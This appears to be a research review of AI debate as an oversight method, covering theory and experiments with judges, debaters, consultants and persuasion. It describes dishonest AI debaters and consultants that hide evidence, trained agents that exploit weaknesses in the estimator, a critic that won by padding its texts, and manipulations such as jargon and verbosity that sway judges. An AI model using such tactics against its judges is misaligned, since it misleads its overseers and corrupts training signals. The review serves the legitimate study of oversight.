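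The stability assumption rules out arguments in which small misjudgements of the sub-claims add up to a large misjudgement of the conclusion. If Bob's probability for every sub-claim is within ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the main claim must be within ρ × ε, where ρ is a number that measures how fragile the argument is. The examples work out as follows:

| Argument | Smallest error on some sub-claim that lets Bob deny a true conclusion | ρ |
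|---|---|---|
| All of 100 steps must hold | 0.01 | 100 |
| Most of 99 papers support a finding, and 50 do | 0.02 | 50 |
| Most of 99 papers support a finding, and 66 do | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers support a finding, and all do | 0.51 | 2.0 |

The definition has changed since 2025. The original preprint limited the error in Bob's probability for each sub-claim, given the answers to the earlier ones. But Bob can also say that there is a 1% chance that all 99 papers are wrong together. His overall probability for each paper is then off by only 0.01, while his probability for the second paper, given that the first is wrong, is off by 1. Three other researchers found an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition, and they joined as authors. The July 2026 version uses overall probabilities instead.

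### What the theorem proves

Under the theorem, an honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of sub-claims, whatever Bob does. This requires that her argument is stable and that she knows the correct answer to every sub-claim. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, so an Alice who is right on 60% of questions would earn about 60% as much as an honest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from this that when Alice settles on her best strategy and Bob responds with his, she answers nearly all questions correctly.

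Only the half of the result about honest arguments requires the argument to be stable. If an argument is fragile, Bob can keep Alice's reward low whether it is true or false, so training doesn't reward her for an obfuscated lie but may also fail to reward her for a sound proof.

Fragility also means training needs more debates, because the difference in reward between honesty and lying shrinks with every level. With three levels, getting a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^3 debates, which is 8 for ρ = 2 and a million for ρ = 100. A million is no better than picking steps at random.

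Bob's task is also harder than the examples suggest. He has to track every combination of true and false sub-claims, and the bound on the computation he needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. With 10 sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. Splitting a claim into 100 sub-claims at once, as in the example, would be infeasible under this bound, so Alice has to use more rounds with only a few sub-claims in each.

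The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could use this method on questions whose answers are unknown. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but ordinary training would have to find him another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt to her arguments.

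As in other forms of debate, the two sides must also be roughly equal. In a discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that the two debaters, Alice and Bob, should be the same model or similar ones. Charlie Steiner, a reader, pointed out that Alice could steer towards claims the judge always gets wrong. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue that the protocol does not solve.

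### Whether real arguments are stable

Some arguments can clearly withstand doubt about any one piece of evidence, as Alice needs hers to. Researchers who combine the results of many studies often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and a conclusion that never changes does not depend on any single study. In software, Alice could support her code with many overlapping tests, so that the case for it survives doubts about any one of them.

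Mathematical proofs are an exception, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the rest. This seems sensible, but many practical arguments also have many necessary parts. A plan can fail at any stage, and a security review has to rule out every way in. A few necessary conditions do little harm, since four of them give ρ = 4. Long chains of them are a problem, and obfuscated arguments are also most effective there.

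Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In Barnes's view, the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, because the difficulty there was accepting sound but fragile arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. Barnes was responding to the 2025 definition, but the objection still applies to the corrected one, since a conclusion that needs all of its 100 steps still has ρ = 100. A better protocol would take account of whether the debaters could quickly find an error if there were one. Mathematicians can often do this with a proposed lemma, even when the full proof is very long.

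Barnes also conceded that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have argued badly, and might have found stronger arguments by drawing on more independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving rely on such evidence too, but ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a newcomer to the field, considers the case where they are not. If each of 99 sources is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is almost never wrong. But if all of them copied the same original, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, however many sources are added. Checking the sources one at a time would not show which case holds.

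### Experiments since 2020

Michael and colleagues did not see obfuscated arguments as a significant problem in their setting, where both debaters could read the story they argued about. This is unsurprising, because a false claim about a story usually conflicts with some passage that the honest debater can find and quote. Their finding is good evidence about reading comprehension, but weak evidence about long technical arguments that have no passage to quote.

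Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments on scalable oversight since the 2020 post had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. Barnes wanted future studies to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether they get the right answer almost every time. Showing that debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin takes many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap and shallow ones.

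Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play prover-estimator games. The agents did not learn the honest play that the theory predicts. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into play that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou concluded that even when a game has the right incentives at equilibrium, gradient-based training, the standard way to train neural networks, may not reach that equilibrium.

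Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, has proposed a test of how often debaters can find stable arguments. They would debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but valid proof, so checking it step by step would not show whether it was the textbook's. The honest debater would have to convince the judge by arguing about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

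## Judges who lack the facts

Most debate experiments create a knowledge gap the way Pfau proposed, by showing the debaters a text and hiding it from the judge. An ordinary person can then stand in for a judge who knows less than the AI systems.

### Hiding a story

Experimenters usually use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They keep the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Some studies use only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge helps little. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges' initial estimates were within five percentage points of 50% in 91% of debates.

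The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, the debaters' arguments and any passages they quote. Software compares each quotation with the story and marks the ones that match word for word, so the judge knows that the debater didn't invent them.

### Two early studies in which arguments did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

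The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question. They could open the story but had little time to read it. They were most accurate when they also had excerpts, less accurate when they had both excerpts and arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because the writers had worked independently and so hadn't responded to each other.

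*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments. It also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 candidates, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. With the story and excerpts alone, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. With the arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the scoring encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since two annotators rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

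In both studies, the comparison group already had well-chosen excerpts and could look through the story. The results suggest that arguments add little when a judge has good evidence and a few minutes to read. They are less informative about a judge who depends on the debaters for all the evidence.

### Judges who never see the story

Michael and colleagues gave judges no direct access to the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts.

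*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI debaters and tried to make them more persuasive. The debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument. A model that had not seen the story then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. AI models also served as judges.

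| Study | Debaters or consultant | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate had no advantage in the earlier study when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing as a consultant defending a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

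This suggested that skill might help in debate but do harm in consultancy, because a consultant who argues better also lies better, and only a debater faces an opponent who improves too. Khan and colleagues tested this by varying the model and how it selected arguments. An AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they were arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill.

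That is encouraging, since training debaters to win would also make them more persuasive. But picking the best of 16 arguments is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning, which can change how the debater writes. The models' earlier training had also encouraged honesty, which may have handicapped the dishonest side.

Letting human judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates. This surprised the researchers, because a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. Letting the judge interrupt had seemed to help in Irving and Askell's informal trials, but Khan and colleagues' debates were about short questions on a story, where misunderstandings may be less likely.

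### What a verified quotation is worth

Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues compared three versions of the debate using an AI judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguing in free text gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. The researchers still allowed both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because people find quotations without explanation hard to read. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

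A real quotation can support a false reading. In one story from the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, a machine has captured some people in a spaceship and does not want them to be hurt. The question is whether the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, which is the correct answer, or to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the machine saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters.

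The quotation proves that the machine has masters, but not who they are. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good objection, but no short quotation can prove that something is absent. The opposing writer also quoted the machine's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you", which the judge can check. A consultant defending the wrong answer could leave that line out.

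The main problem in consultancy was that consultants left out evidence. Khan and colleagues examined every wrong judgement in their main test with people. In 74% of those from consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues put the figure at 52% for their human consultants. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

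In a debate, the opponent can produce the missing passage but must first find it. Poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the wrong debate judgements in the study by Khan and colleagues and 46% in the study by Michael and colleagues. More skilled debaters might avoid many of these mistakes. Mistakes may be harder to avoid when quotations cannot easily show the correct answer, as Khan and colleagues found in 26% of wrong debate judgements. For instance, a character's motive may be clear from the whole story but not from any one passage.

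Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In the debates between people, judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong judgements, and in 25% they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A wrong judgement could have several causes, so these percentages overlap.

### From missing facts to missing skill

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information but can understand it as well as the debaters can. Once a debater quotes the right sentence, the judge may know everything necessary to answer. But quoting the decisive line of a topology proof would not help a judge who doesn't know topology, even if software confirmed that the line was genuine.

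Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that differences in reasoning or persuasive skill might produce different results. Khan and colleagues expected other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. They also noted that an AI system may know things it can't trace to any source. A debater could then be right but have no source to quote.

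Hiding the text from the judge can also make debate look more useful than it is. A judge who starts with no information can benefit from almost any relevant passage, even one quoted by a dishonest debater. If debate helps only by revealing hidden passages, it should help much less when the judge can read the whole text.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Only three of their nine question sets came with a text that the judge could not see. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one of them included images. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

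Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy is easy to beat, so Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the judge could not see the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, a small model, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the text worked better still, even for Gemma.

On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the gain from debate mostly disappeared:

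| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Less accurate |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging a model no stronger than itself. Kenton and colleagues suggested that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge arguments, so training them as judges might help. If they are right, these results understate what debate could do.

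In experiments where the AI system argued for the answer it preferred, a consultant with no opponent persuaded the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected many more wrong answers but also more right ones. Because the AI system usually chose the right answer, debate did not always improve overall accuracy, but it did reduce the risk of rewarding an AI system for its mistakes.

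### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden from the judge. A proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it is correct. Both argue their positions, and a weaker model then judges the solution. The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither has to defend a position it rejects. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

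Most of the proposed solutions were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic classified solutions better than the judge could alone and the judge checked what the critic said.

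The critic needs to be better than the judge because the judges seem to have largely followed it. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score in debate was within three points of the critic's. For example, a judge who classifies 80% of solutions correctly can reach 90% by following a critic who is right 90% of the time. If the critic is also right only 80% of the time, the judge gains only by telling which of them is wrong in a given case. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge.

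In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was not enough. How the critic compared with the judge mattered more. When Elasky and colleagues replaced one judge with a model as strong as the critic, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better than the original without a critic and about the same with one.

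The judge also has to check criticisms. In one programming problem, the proposed program failed when the input was zero. The critic pointed this out but misstated what the program would print. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, then wrongly said the program had a special rule for zero, and declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

This judge often relied on what the debaters said. A separate model reviewed a sample of its correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 82% of those reached after consultancy but only 31% of those reached after debate. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in more than 90% of their correct verdicts after debate.

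The critic's opening statement, not the later rebuttals, provided nearly all the benefit. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit in the two pairs where Elasky and colleagues tried it. This suggests the judge needed an independent check more than additional argument.

The explanation rests on only five pairs, and neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two conditions. The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions, and one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points when they were simpler. The result does not carry over directly to debates in which one side has to defend a wrong answer, because this critic was free to agree.

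### Endorsing wrong answers and rejecting right ones

In training, the kind of mistake a judge makes matters as well as the number. When a judge endorses a wrong answer, training rewards the flawed reasoning behind it, whereas when a judge rejects a right answer, the AI system only misses a reward it should have had. Elasky and colleagues consider endorsing a wrong answer the more serious error.

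In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of all cases in which the judge endorsed a wrong answer, and the second is the percentage in which it rejected a right one.

| Debater and judge | Judge sees answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
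| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

These percentages are of all cases, so they make the judges look harder to fool than they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers to 45 of the 120 puzzles. The judge endorsed 22 of those 45 answers in consultancy, or almost half, and 10 in debate. The judge rejected only one of the 75 right answers in consultancy and none in debate.

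For the Gemini and Claude pairs, hearing only the proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise right answers, but also led it to accept more wrong ones. Adding a critic removed much of this side effect. Claude Opus 4.5 still accepted slightly more wrong answers after a debate than when it saw only the answer, though it made far fewer mistakes overall.

The critics also erred mostly by agreeing too readily. They endorsed wrong solutions in 7% to 20% of all cases. They objected to correct solutions in less than 2% of cases on the visual puzzles and in 3% to 11% on the programming problems. A judge who trusts the critic will therefore reward many of the mistakes that the critic misses.

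### Concepts the judge does not have

A weak judge may be able to check a failing input or a mismatched puzzle square, but some arguments may depend on concepts that the judge has never learned or could not understand. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in their original proposal for debate.

One critic of debate illustrated the problem with a time traveller who has to convince a judge from 1800 that the traveller played the video game Fortnite earlier that day. An equally knowledgeable opponent denies it. The traveller would have to explain electricity, computers and the internet, and the judge cannot check that any of these exist. Explaining them might take too long, and some judges might never understand them. A false account could then win because it is simpler than the true one.

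Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, replied that the judge only has to find the claim about electricity more plausible than the opponent's denial, and does not need to understand everything. The opponent must choose one part of the story to attack and cannot later switch to another, so the traveller doesn't have to defend every part. Shah argued that a judge above some threshold of ability could in principle handle any concept this way.

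The critic largely accepted this but raised a harder case, in which both debaters know that present-day physics is fundamentally wrong. The dishonest debater can argue from the theory the judge already believes, while the honest one has to introduce an unfamiliar theory. If the judge stops early, the dishonest debater wins. Shah answered that the honest debater can begin by showing where the familiar theory fails, which takes less time than teaching the true one, and then introduce the new theory gradually.

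This persuaded the critic that refuting a lie is often easier than it looks, but the critic still doubted that human judges would always choose the most reasonable answer. Both agreed that the main question was whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Shah's reply is strongest when the honest debater can find a flaw and the judge can recognise it. Obfuscated arguments can make the flaw too hard to find. The judge that invented a special rule for zero failed to recognise the flaw, even though the critic had named the exact input to check. That judge was a small AI model, so its mistake is weak evidence about people, but it shows that narrowing a dispute to one checkable point does not guarantee that the judge will check it.

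The story experiments cannot show whether judges can assess debates that depend on concepts they lack, because their judges already had the concepts they needed. OpenAI's early physics debates came closer to testing this, because their judges had to assess principles they did not know well, and those judges were unreliable.

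## Length, jargon, fallacies and speaking order

A judge may know all the relevant facts and concepts and still be swayed by how a debater presents them. Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested this in a detective-story experiment, published in October 2026, using debates that anyone can follow.

### Debates about four mysteries

The stories came from a collection whose readers vote on which suspects are guilty. For each of four stories, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent character whom readers had also suspected. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One debater correctly accuses a guest whose pointed heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet, and the other accuses a colonel whose suit has large pockets.

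Each side spoke three times, first to recount the facts, then to make its accusation and finally to give a rebuttal. Each of the 369 participants read one debate but not the story itself. They chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit and earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated versions, which makes 68 debates in all. In a manipulated version, an AI model had rewritten one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

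- **Anchoring:** giving too much weight to a point introduced early
- **Overlooked fallacies:** accepting faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options
- **Jargon:** taking technical or legal language as a sign of expertise
- **Verbosity:** taking a longer argument for a better one

The manipulated side accused the culprit in half of these versions and the rival in the other half, which separates the effect of a manipulation from the effect of being right.

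### The size of the shift

Call the side that speaks first A and the other B. Liu and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes with two possible values:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

Here p is the probability that a judge chooses A. X is 1 if A's speeches were manipulated, −1 if B's were, and 0 in a plain debate. The constant α measures how much judges favour A regardless of manipulation, and β measures how much manipulation shifts them towards the side that uses it.

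The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, so the model predicts that 69.3% of judges choose A when A is manipulated and 52.0% when B is. Moving the manipulation from B to A therefore raises A's share by about 17 percentage points. The average benefit to the side that uses it is half of this, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
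|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one. There was also no evidence that the four effects differed in size. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the manipulations moved verdicts as a group, but a designer can't tell from it which of them to worry about most.

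The plain debates fit the model less well. In them, 70.8% of judges chose A, slightly more than the 66.9% who chose A when A was manipulated. At face value, manipulation helped B a great deal but did not help A. This may be chance, since only 72 judges saw plain debates, but it means that the evidence for a shift comes mainly from comparing the two manipulated groups.

### What else could have moved the judges

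The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from speeches chosen for their effect, and ordinary jargon or padding may do less. The plain speeches were not selected this way, so some of the rewritten ones may have been more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the intended bias. However, training would also select speeches that win, and from far more attempts, so the selection is arguably realistic as a test of what a debater might learn to do.

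The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which may explain the verbosity result. A judge who gives weight to a second relevant reason isn't necessarily making a mistake. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether AI judges favour length or quality by comparing an answer with a padded version of itself, and a complete answer with a shortened one. A judge that goes only by length prefers the longer text both times, while one that goes by quality prefers it only in the second comparison. Three of the five AI models tended to prefer the padded answer, although all five could recognise completeness. The same test would work with human judges of debates.

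A more serious limitation for debate is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. When the wrong side used a fallacy, the honest debater did not point it out, although debate relies on such objections. The experiment measures how easily presentation sways judges, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

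In the plain debates, the judges were right about half the time, no better than guessing, whereas the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were usually right. People who can't tell from the evidence which side is right are probably easier to sway by style, so the effect might be smaller in debates where a verified quotation settles the matter.

### Noticing a manipulation

After the verdict, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed biased debating. 55% said yes for manipulated debates, compared with 49% for unmanipulated ones. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation.

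Judges who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead judges to discount the argument. But judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, so they may instead have seen bias in the side they had already rejected.

Noticing the manipulation did not make judges more accurate. Those who spotted the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the rest were right 51% of the time. This makes sense because the manipulated side was right in half the debates, so distrusting it leads to the wrong answer as often as the right one. To be more accurate, a judge has to work out whether the argument is sound apart from its jargon.

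Familiarity with a bias didn't protect people either. Participants who said they knew it well followed it as often as those who did not. Training might do more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played training a language model had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI agents afterwards. Those agents had no opponents, however, whereas a debate judge who becomes more sceptical of both sides still has to choose one.

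Liu and colleagues propose having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They take the idea from courtrooms, where checklists have reduced the variation between judges. They did not test it in debate, and it could reduce variation without reducing systematic errors, since judges can agree on the wrong verdict.

Scoring rubrics, which list criteria and award points for each, may have the same weakness. Before the experiment, an AI judge scored every debate on six criteria, including evidence and logic, and the researchers regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30. Speeches written to contain fallacies still passed, so a high score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for AI judges, reports that the order of the criteria and small changes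 in their wording can also distort the verdict. Neither result shows how a person would do with a rubric.

Another suggestion is to direct judges towards physical evidence. Of the 242 participants whose explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Nearly all of this difference came from the necklace story, in which the heel marks were the decisive clue. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, but only 4 of the other 16 were. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, and in the remaining two stories hardly anyone mentioned physical evidence.

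Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from manipulation. In manipulated debates, judges who relied on it sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave an explanation. Nobody has yet shown that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, and it could make their decisions worse if a debater offered a misleading physical clue.

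### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Each story had the same speaking order in every version, so this comparison is between two stories and two others. The apparently large first-speaker advantage could therefore come from differences between the stories. The accuracy figures below cover only participants whose explanations the researchers analysed.

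| Story | Who accused the culprit | Readers' guilty votes, culprit and rival | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First speaker | 1,463 and 289 | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | First speaker | 1,040 and 913 | 66% |
| Stolen trophy | Second speaker | 1,161 and 190 | 51% |
| Missing briefcase | Second speaker | 830 and 594 | 29% |

The readers' votes give some reason to take the order effect seriously, because they suggest that the second pair of stories was not much harder overall. In each pair, the culprit got far more votes than the rival in one story, and the vote was closer in the other. But the readers saw the full stories, while the judges saw only the facts and arguments the debaters presented, so one pair of debates could have been harder even if the original stories were not. Running every story in both orders would settle whether the order or the difficulty of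 the debates explains the effect.

The fixed order is not a problem for the main result, because each manipulation appeared on both sides of every story.

Results from other studies differ on which speaking position is better. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the second debater had the advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) found that AI agents had more influence when they spoke first, but those agents were discussing a question to reach a joint answer, with no judge to persuade. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues showed very little positional bias in debates. The debaters in that study wrote each round simultaneously, so position meant only which argument appeared first on the page.

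In theory, the last speaker should benefit, since the opponent cannot answer a bold final claim. Kovařík and Carey use this to suggest a test that works even when nobody knows the right answer. If a judge gives an answer a 70% probability in one speaking order and 30% in the other, at least one verdict must be off by 20 points or more, whatever the correct probability is. A large change when the order is reversed is therefore a sign that the debate is not leading the judge to the truth.

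A designer can easily make the contest fair by choosing the order at random or having both sides speak at once. A random order stops either debater from benefiting on average, but the order can still affect an individual verdict. Khan and colleagues had their AI judges decide every debate twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time. Human judges would remember the first reading, so each order would need different people.

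### More claims, more persuasion

The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to win against an AI judge by writing ever longer texts. Large experiments on persuasion suggest that people also respond to sheer quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human persuader tried to change the other person's mind about a British policy question. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

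The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI systems were still more persuasive. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

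The researchers also limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters'. Its advantage disappeared:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points less persuasive than unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

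The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

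The experiment shows that length and speed together mattered, but not how much each contributed. The link with the number of claims is a correlation, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why it exists. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is clearly an error of judgement.

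The result also seems to depend on the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that the new experiments took place in contrived conditions and doubts that AI systems persuade as well as professionals in the wider world. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) supports some of this caution, since eight weeks of covert persuasion did little, although a single open conversation moved opinions considerably. But a debate judge, who reads arguments attentively in a single session, is more like a laboratory participant. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again five to ten months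 later. This fading does little to help a judge, who decides straight after reading.

These conversations were one-sided, so they are weaker evidence about debate. Nobody challenged the AI's false claims or supplied the facts it left out, so the participants had to do all the checking themselves. In a debate between two AI systems, both sides can write quickly and at length, so neither has the advantage an AI has over a slow human opponent. Policy questions also have no agreed answers, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, whereas debate experiments can count how often the judge is wrong. The studies show that making many claims can persuade people, but not that it would beat an opponent who is free to attack the weakest one.

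### What word limits can do

Word limits, unlike checklists, are already common in debate experiments. Khan and colleagues used them after finding that their AI judge preferred longer arguments even when those were worse. When debaters with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words competed, those who wrote more tended to win. In the main experiments, debaters were limited to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, so that a full transcript stayed within 900 words.

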